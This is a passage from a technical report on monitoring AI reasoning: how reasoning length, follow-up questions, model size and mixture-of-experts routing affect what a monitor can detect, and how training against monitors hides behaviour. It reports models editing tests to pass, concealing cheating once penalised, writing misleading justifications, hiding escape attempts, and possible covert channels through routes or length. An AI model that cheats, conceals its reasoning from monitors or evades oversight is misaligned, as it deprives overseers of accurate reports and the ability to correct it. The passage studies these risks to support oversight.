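Length is also hard to interpret as a sign of misbehaviour, because misbehaviour need not take much reasoning. A model can falsely claim in one sentence to have finished a task, whereas an honest attempt at the same task might take thousands of tokens. None of these four studies compares honest runs with dishonest ones.

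### What longer reasoning gives a monitor

The case for length as reading material is much stronger. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested OpenAI's models and several others with three kinds of test:

| Type of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The same task with and without a change to the prompt | Whether the change influenced the answer | A patient's own diagnosis appears in a medical case |
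| Process | A problem with only a few known ways to solve it | Evidence that the model used one of them | A physics problem that needs a particular theorem |
| Outcome property | A task where the researchers can check the behaviour independently | Whether the behaviour occurred | An impossible coding task that a model can pass only by cheating |

Their score multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor catches) by the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone). A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. For intervention tests, the true positive rate is the same capped ratio that Wang and colleagues used for Ouro, but multiplying by the true negative rate means that false alarms lower the score. For process tests, the team sets the true negative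 rate to 1, because a wrong answer may still rest on the right theorem. A monitor that flags too many cases would therefore score too high on those tests.

When Guan and colleagues raised the effort setting, the models wrote more and the scores generally rose. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and answers. In two large reinforcement learning runs, changes in the average score also largely followed changes in the amount of reasoning, including a marked fall midway through training for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

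Longer reasoning helps only if the added text is relevant. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. At first the score fell mainly because the reasoning became much shorter. The length then levelled off, but the score kept falling as some chains of thought shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". A monitor that checked only for a minimum length would have missed this later decline.

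Monitors also missed real cases of lying in tests where the tools failed and the model should have admitted that it could not finish. Lying about this takes almost no reasoning, so a longer chain of thought may still not mention it.

An overseer can get more text by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint. OpenAI reports that this improved monitoring, especially when the model had first answered at low reasoning effort. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the model's reply to the follow-up question and not the new reasoning behind it.

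### Trading model size for readable reasoning

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may reach the same answer with less written reasoning. To study this, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. At equal ability, a smaller model at high effort was generally easier to monitor than a larger one at low effort.

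This swap requires extra computation and sometimes slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose a large model uses 6 units of computation per token and solves a task in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 1 unit per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The small model uses a third more computation but produces eight times as much text for the monitor to read. It may also take longer to answer, which the study did not count.

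OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The ability tests also covered the same subjects as the training. More importantly, swapping in the smaller model works only if it can do the task at all. In *OckBench*, the small Qwen3.5-9B wrote 4.4 times as much as the largest model in its family but solved 21.5% of the problems, while the larger model solved 67.5%. An operator who needs the larger model's ability would have to raise that model's effort setting instead.

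Training might also make short reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model more when its reasoning reveals more about its output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Monitoring improved even for a model that earlier training had taught to compress its reasoning.

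### GPT-6 Astra at equal lengths

Astra's results show why it matters whether researchers compare models at the same effort or length. At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability in almost every test environment, partly because its chains of thought were more often empty or nearly empty, so OpenAI also compared the two at equal lengths. Astra was still harder to monitor at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning grew longer.

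With enough text, the gap largely closed in tests with impossible coding tasks, secret harmful side tasks and missing medical evidence, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient suggests a diagnosis. In the diagnosis test, the patient's suggestion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent. In short chains of thought about impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

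An operator could therefore recover much, but not all, of the lost monitorability by raising Astra's effort setting. Comparing the models at equal reasoning lengths somewhat understates the drop for a customer who upgrades and keeps the same setting, because Astra usually needs a higher setting than Sol to write the same amount.

Longer reasoning also helps monitoring because models control what they write less well when they reason for longer. OpenAI found this in March 2026, and the same is true of Astra. In a test where Astra had to break out of a restricted environment without a monitor noticing, it accidentally mentioned the plan more often at higher reasoning effort.

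A high effort setting does not guarantee written reasoning, however. In the attack test described earlier, Astra wrote much less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning, although OpenAI had asked it only to carry out the attack, not to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack. In another test, where OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, mentioning the monitor left the monitor's success rate about the same. Missing reasoning at a high setting is still a good reason to examine the actions closely.

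Such cases may become more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports Pachocki's point that better pretraining lets models do more without writing. It adds that some architectural changes have the same effect, regardless of what role architecture played in Astra's case. The UK AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its own tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

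### Judging a length against its own task

An overseer who still wants to use length as a signal should compare each run with earlier runs of the same task, on the same model version and at the same effort setting. Ratios work better than differences, because a few very long runs would otherwise dominate. If $L$ is the length of the run and $m$ is the median for the task, a convenient measure is the number of doublings:

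$$d = \log_2 \frac{L}{m}$$

Suppose a coding assistant writes a median of 2,000 tokens when it repairs a failing test, and two-thirds of its runs fall between 1,000 and 4,000. A run of 16,000 tokens is then three doublings above the median. If the lengths follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, about one run in 750 will be at least that long by chance. For a mathematical proof with a median of 12,000 tokens, a run of 16,000 would be less than half a doubling above the median, which is ordinary.

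Even a result this rare should be interpreted carefully, because a service that repairs 10,000 tests a day would see about 13 such runs daily without any misbehaviour. Where the length of the reasoning grows with the size of the input, as in the experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues, the overseer should first predict the median length from the input size. Otherwise the alarm will mostly flag large files.

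Most outliers will have innocent causes:

- The input may be longer than usual, or the request may be ambiguous or impossible.
- An unfamiliar format can throw a model off, as the open grids did in the maze experiments.
- The model may have checked a correct answer several times, or repeated itself until it reached its limit.
- A short run may mean that the model had met the problem in training, or had already worked out the answer earlier in the conversation.
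- The work may have moved into tool calls or the final answer, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out.
- Someone may have changed the effort setting, the token budget or the model.

A model update can shift every baseline at once. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 tokens in *OckBench*, about a quarter of Opus 4.6's 28,582, with nearly the same accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises better results with fewer output tokens.

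In the coding example, an alarm for runs below 500 tokens would at first go off for about 2.3% of runs, or 230 a day. If an update halved the typical length, that would rise to about 16%, or 1,600 a day. An overseer should therefore collect a new baseline before switching the alarm back on. The overseer should also compare the old and new baselines with monitoring results, because an update that halves the reasoning may leave a monitor with too little to read.

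### What a customer can learn from a token count

Customers of closed models usually can't read the full reasoning, and some can't see its length. When Tomlinson and colleagues ran their tests, the interfaces for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the number of reasoning tokens, but those for Claude models did not. Some companies provide summaries of the reasoning instead, but in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

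A count by itself can show that a request hit its budget, that an effort setting had the expected effect, or that an answer came with no written reasoning, but not what the reasoning contained or whether it was honest. When there is no written reasoning, the provider's reasoning monitor has nothing to read, so a customer with a sensitive task might repeat the request at a higher setting or check the result more carefully.

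Counts are most useful for noticing changes in the service. A customer could send the same 100 test prompts every week at the same setting and average the lengths of the resulting reasoning on the scale of doublings. With the variation in the coding example, two weekly averages would typically differ by about 0.14 doublings by chance. A fall of a quarter in typical length is about 0.42 doublings, roughly three times that difference, so it would stand out. The customer would then know that something had changed, such as the model version or the way the provider applies effort settings, and could rerun any safety tests that depended on the old behaviour.

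A customer can also ask follow-up questions but will usually see only the new reply, not the reasoning behind it. In OpenAI's tests, the reply alone improved monitoring less.

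## Finding what these records and tests can miss

A fixed set of test prompts can reveal a change in a service only under the conditions those prompts trigger. Real use can trigger routes, pass counts or effort settings that the tests never did.

### Rare conditions

Suppose a model misbehaves only under some condition, such as a particular combination of experts, and a share $p$ of prompts meets that condition. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

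$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

| Share of prompts that meet the condition | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 10,000 tests | Missed by 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a fraction $p$ of prompts meets a condition, it takes about $3/p$ tests to reduce the chance of missing that condition to 5%. For a condition that one prompt in 10,000 meets, that is 30,000 tests. A service with a million requests a day would receive about 100 such prompts a day.

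Real tests usually do worse than this. Ten thousand prompts written from 50 templates may offer little more variety than 50 prompts. A prompt that meets the condition also exposes the problem only if the model then misbehaves. If that happens one time in ten, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing the problem, up from 37%.

Testers also need to vary the contexts in which words appear, because a test set with a wide vocabulary can still miss many routes. In one example from Ternovtsii and Bilak, 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between a sentence about a river and one about finance. Their models are tiny, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

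The arithmetic applies to any rare condition. Harmful behaviour that appears only on a rare route is possible, but none of the routing studies described earlier found any. Coverage gaps in whole services, however, have happened. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that some traffic from people hired to give feedback on its models had bypassed its classifiers for dangerous biology. The traffic carried an "internal use" flag, and no number of tests on ordinary customer traffic would have found the gap. It lasted almost a year and covered about 133 million exchanges.

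### Services that switch between models

Some services also use a router to choose which whole model answers a request. This router is separate from the routers inside a mixture-of-experts model. 9to5Mac describes automatic routing between quick answers and deeper reasoning as the defining feature of GPT-5 when OpenAI launched it in August 2025. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a third-party summary of OpenAI's document, reports that the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit instructions. The router also kept learning from users' behaviour, so the same prompt could go to a different model a month later even if neither model had changed.

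ChatGPT now leaves more of this choice to the user. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains, paying users pick a thinking level, and different models serve different levels. But several automatic switches remain:

- After a user reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On the $200 plan, using up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance switches the user to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, which changes both the model and the setting.
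- Business accounts have a setting that lets the fastest level use extra thinking automatically.
- In October 2026, OpenAI stated that on Plus and Pro plans this level does not switch up for complex requests, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety".

The closest successor to the GPT-5 router is in ChatGPT Dots, personal assistants that keep working while the user is away. According to *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026), Dots pick a model for each job and can switch models between parts of the same task.

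An evaluator therefore needs to know which model produced each answer. Suppose a service sends 5% of 1,000 test prompts to a second model, and no answer is harmful. The service's overall rate of harmful answers is then probably below 0.3%. But only 50 prompts reached the second model, so its rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. If the service later sends more traffic to that model, the 0.3% estimate no longer applies. An evaluator who sends thousands of prompts from one account might also cross a usage limit and unknowingly test a different model from then on.

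Safety switches matter especially because they act on the prompts that safety testers send. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scores similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity because classifiers hand such requests to Opus 4.8. These scores fairly measure the service, but they provide little information about how Fable 5 would handle a request that the classifiers missed. The developer has to test Fable 5 with the switch turned off to find that out.

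### Whether routes or lengths could carry hidden messages

Another worry is that a model could use its routes to pass on information that never appears in its text. In gpt-oss-20b, a router that selects 4 of 32 experts has

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$$

possible selections, which could hold about 15 bits of information per layer. Over 24 layers, that makes 363 bits per token, a figure that *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* calls an extremely loose upper bound. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, which allows about 112 bits per layer.

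These numbers are upper limits on how much information a routing record can contain. They do not show that a model has a secret channel, because a channel also needs a receiver and a reason to use it.

Within the model, the route offers no extra way to send information. The router computes it from the hidden state, so the route cannot hold anything about a secret that the hidden state lacks. If $S$ is the secret, $x$ the hidden state and $R$ the route, then

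$$I(S;R) \le I(S;x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In gpt-oss-20b, the hidden state has 2,880 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 46,080 bits, about 3,000 times the capacity of one layer's route. Later layers read this hidden state, with the experts' outputs added, and never see the list of selected experts.

Results from Ye and colleagues are also evidence against the routes carrying a lasting message. The part of the hidden state that one router reads is a poor predictor of the next layer's top expert. Each layer mostly computes its routing anew from the rest of the hidden state.

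A receiver outside the model would need access to the routing record. The receiver could be a company that hosts part of a shared model, or someone who measures a chip's power use. Researchers have shown that such a record can expose a user's text. A deliberate message from the model is only a possibility, because training would have to reward routes that some reader acts on, and ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and balanced use of the experts. The risk would be more serious if a developer trained a model together with another program that responds to its routing records.

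Reasoning length has similar limits. If a model can write anywhere from 1 to 32,768 tokens, the length can also carry up to 15 bits, but for the whole response. One written token from the gpt-oss vocabulary can carry up to 17.6 bits, so a model could pass more information to its own later reasoning in a single token than in the total number of tokens.

Chance variation would reduce the information that length could carry much further. In the earlier coding example, about two-thirds of runs fell between half and twice the median, so a reader could reliably distinguish only lengths that differ by a factor of about 16. The whole range would then hold about four such lengths, or two bits. A model with precise control over its length could send more. Secret signalling through length is also only a possibility, because the receiver would still have to see the count, as some customers do, and training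 would still have to give the model a reason to signal.

Researchers can look for a hidden channel by disrupting it while keeping the visible meaning. Anthropic did this by replacing Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. This did not lower the model's performance, so in mathematics it was not relying on a private code in the exact words.

### Training against a monitor

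The third risk is that a record stops reflecting the model's behaviour once training rewards or penalises the record. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) demonstrated this for written reasoning. The paper first showed how much the reasoning helped a monitor detect cheating during the training of a frontier model. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught 95% of instances of two common kinds of cheating, while one that saw only actions caught 60%.

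They then trained a less advanced model to repair code until its tests passed. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. To measure cheating independently of the monitor, the team restored the original tests and ran them again. If the code then failed, the model had cheated.

When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more, but it wrote about cheating so openly that a monitor reading only its reasoning caught nearly every case. In a second version, the model earned the reward only if it also avoided triggering the monitor. It then cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

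Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs cheat at first and the monitor catches 490. After training, 300 runs cheat and the monitor catches 3. Cheating has fallen by only 40%, but alarms have fallen by 99%, so a developer without the independent measure could conclude that cheating had almost stopped.

Early in training, the penalty clearly helped, producing more genuine solutions and no more cheating. The concealment came later, and Baker and colleagues warn that developers may not be able to tell when it begins. The experiment was limited in that the cheating was simple enough to need little reasoning, and a monitor with access to the actions as well could have detected it more easily.

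*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning became less revealing in two of three training environments even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the monitor less accurate in all three. Keeping monitors out of rewards therefore removes only one cause of the problem.

Some of the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started with a small model that had learned in training to evade a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They added a training stage that rewards the model for reasoning that reveals more about its output. The reward grows with the gap between how likely the output is after its own chain of thought and how likely it is, on average, after several chains of thought for the same prompt. The stage also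 limits changes in the output that follows a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from inventing private meanings.

Afterwards, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest runs, up from 2.9%. Without the limit on changes, it caught 54.5% of the cheating, still missing nearly half, and wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest runs. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised the catch rate to only 3.9%.

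Training pressure can also be accidental. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The August report quoted by thezvi revised this to 5.1% and gave 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Thezvi describes the figures as lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more such leaks after thinking it had removed almost all of them.

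The size of the effect is uncertain. Reward code with access to the reasoning may not use it, for example when it checks only whether a calculation is right. But some of the affected code included models that judge responses, and these might have given lower scores when the reasoning openly stated a plan to cheat. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed the model's reasoning much. According to thezvi, the company now believes the error substantially damaged monitorability.

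### How far this applies to routes and counts

Training already shapes routes, most often through balancing losses, which *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes as common practice. The safety methods from Kim and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues also train routes directly on harmful requests. Both show that a developer can control routes, but neither group tested whether a penalty could remove a warning signal from the routes while the harmful behaviour remained. This form of the risk is plausible for routes, but these studies do not demonstrate it.

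Routes may be at least as vulnerable as text, for two reasons. First, Engmann and colleagues found that removing most of a layer's active experts often made little difference to the next token. If several experts can do nearly the same work, a model could change its route with little loss of performance. Second, developers can adjust router scores directly through a training loss, whereas a reward for written reasoning usually works through trial and error.

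Accidental pressure is probably less common for routes, because reward code usually scores text and actions. Developers who replay routes during reinforcement learning store them in the training system, but replay only makes two programs use the same experts and does not reward one route over another. A mistake like Anthropic's would become possible if reward code could also read those records.

Developers are under more routine pressure to reduce reasoning length and pass counts, because doing so saves money. Baker and colleagues warn that a length penalty could move reasoning from the text into the model's internal computation. A detector that relies on length could then miss this shift, because the developer would expect the penalty to shorten the reasoning anyway.

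### Checks an overseer can run

An overseer can start with a simple coverage count, recording how many tests used each expert in each layer and comparing this with live traffic. If live traffic often uses an expert that the tests rarely use, the tests are probably missing relevant material. In a basic count of this kind, Ternovtsii and Bilak found that only 3 of 8,192 experts went unused across 50 batches of text.

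Covering every expert once is a weak requirement. In gpt-oss-20b, the average expert would run about 12,500 times in 100,000 tokens. Counting pairs of experts that run together is more demanding but still practical, with 496 possible pairs per layer and 11,904 in the whole model. The overseer should also count distinct prompts, since one long document can use an expert thousands of times. Because routes can change with the serving software, the counts should come from the setup customers use.

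Tests should cover every depth and effort setting that the service permits, as well as every model it can switch to. Testing only the highest setting is not enough, because a model may perform best at a lower one. Anthropic corrected its system card to state that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, at high effort rather than maximum effort. Each combination of model and settings also needs enough tests. With two models, three effort levels and four depths, 10,000 tests spread evenly give only about 417 per combination. If no test finds a problem, the failure rate for one combination could still be about 0.7%, compared with 0.03% for the average over all combinations.

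A developer can check that monitoring records stay out of training rewards by inspecting the exact inputs to the reward code. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a commentary on the incidents, suggests looking at 100 random samples. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 samples include none of them is only about 0.02%. At 0.2%, the rate that Anthropic later estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, that chance is 82%, and the developer would need about 1,500 samples to reduce it to 5%.

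The commentary also proposes an automatic test that can cover far more episodes. The developer changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. The same test works for routing records, pass counts and token counts. Some rewards vary at random, so the developer should first measure how much they change when the inputs stay the same.

A record kept out of the reward code can still influence training indirectly. If developers fix only the problems that a monitor flags, training may gradually favour the ones it misses. Anthropic tries to limit this effect. When one of its main monitors finds a problem, the company builds a separate test for developing the fix and uses a third set of material for training.

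An outside overseer can ask for evidence of these checks and test the result independently. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's monitorability datasets and the code for scoring them. If a record has already influenced a reward, the overseer should test it again against behaviour that can be verified without that record, as Baker and colleagues did by undoing the model's changes to the tests.
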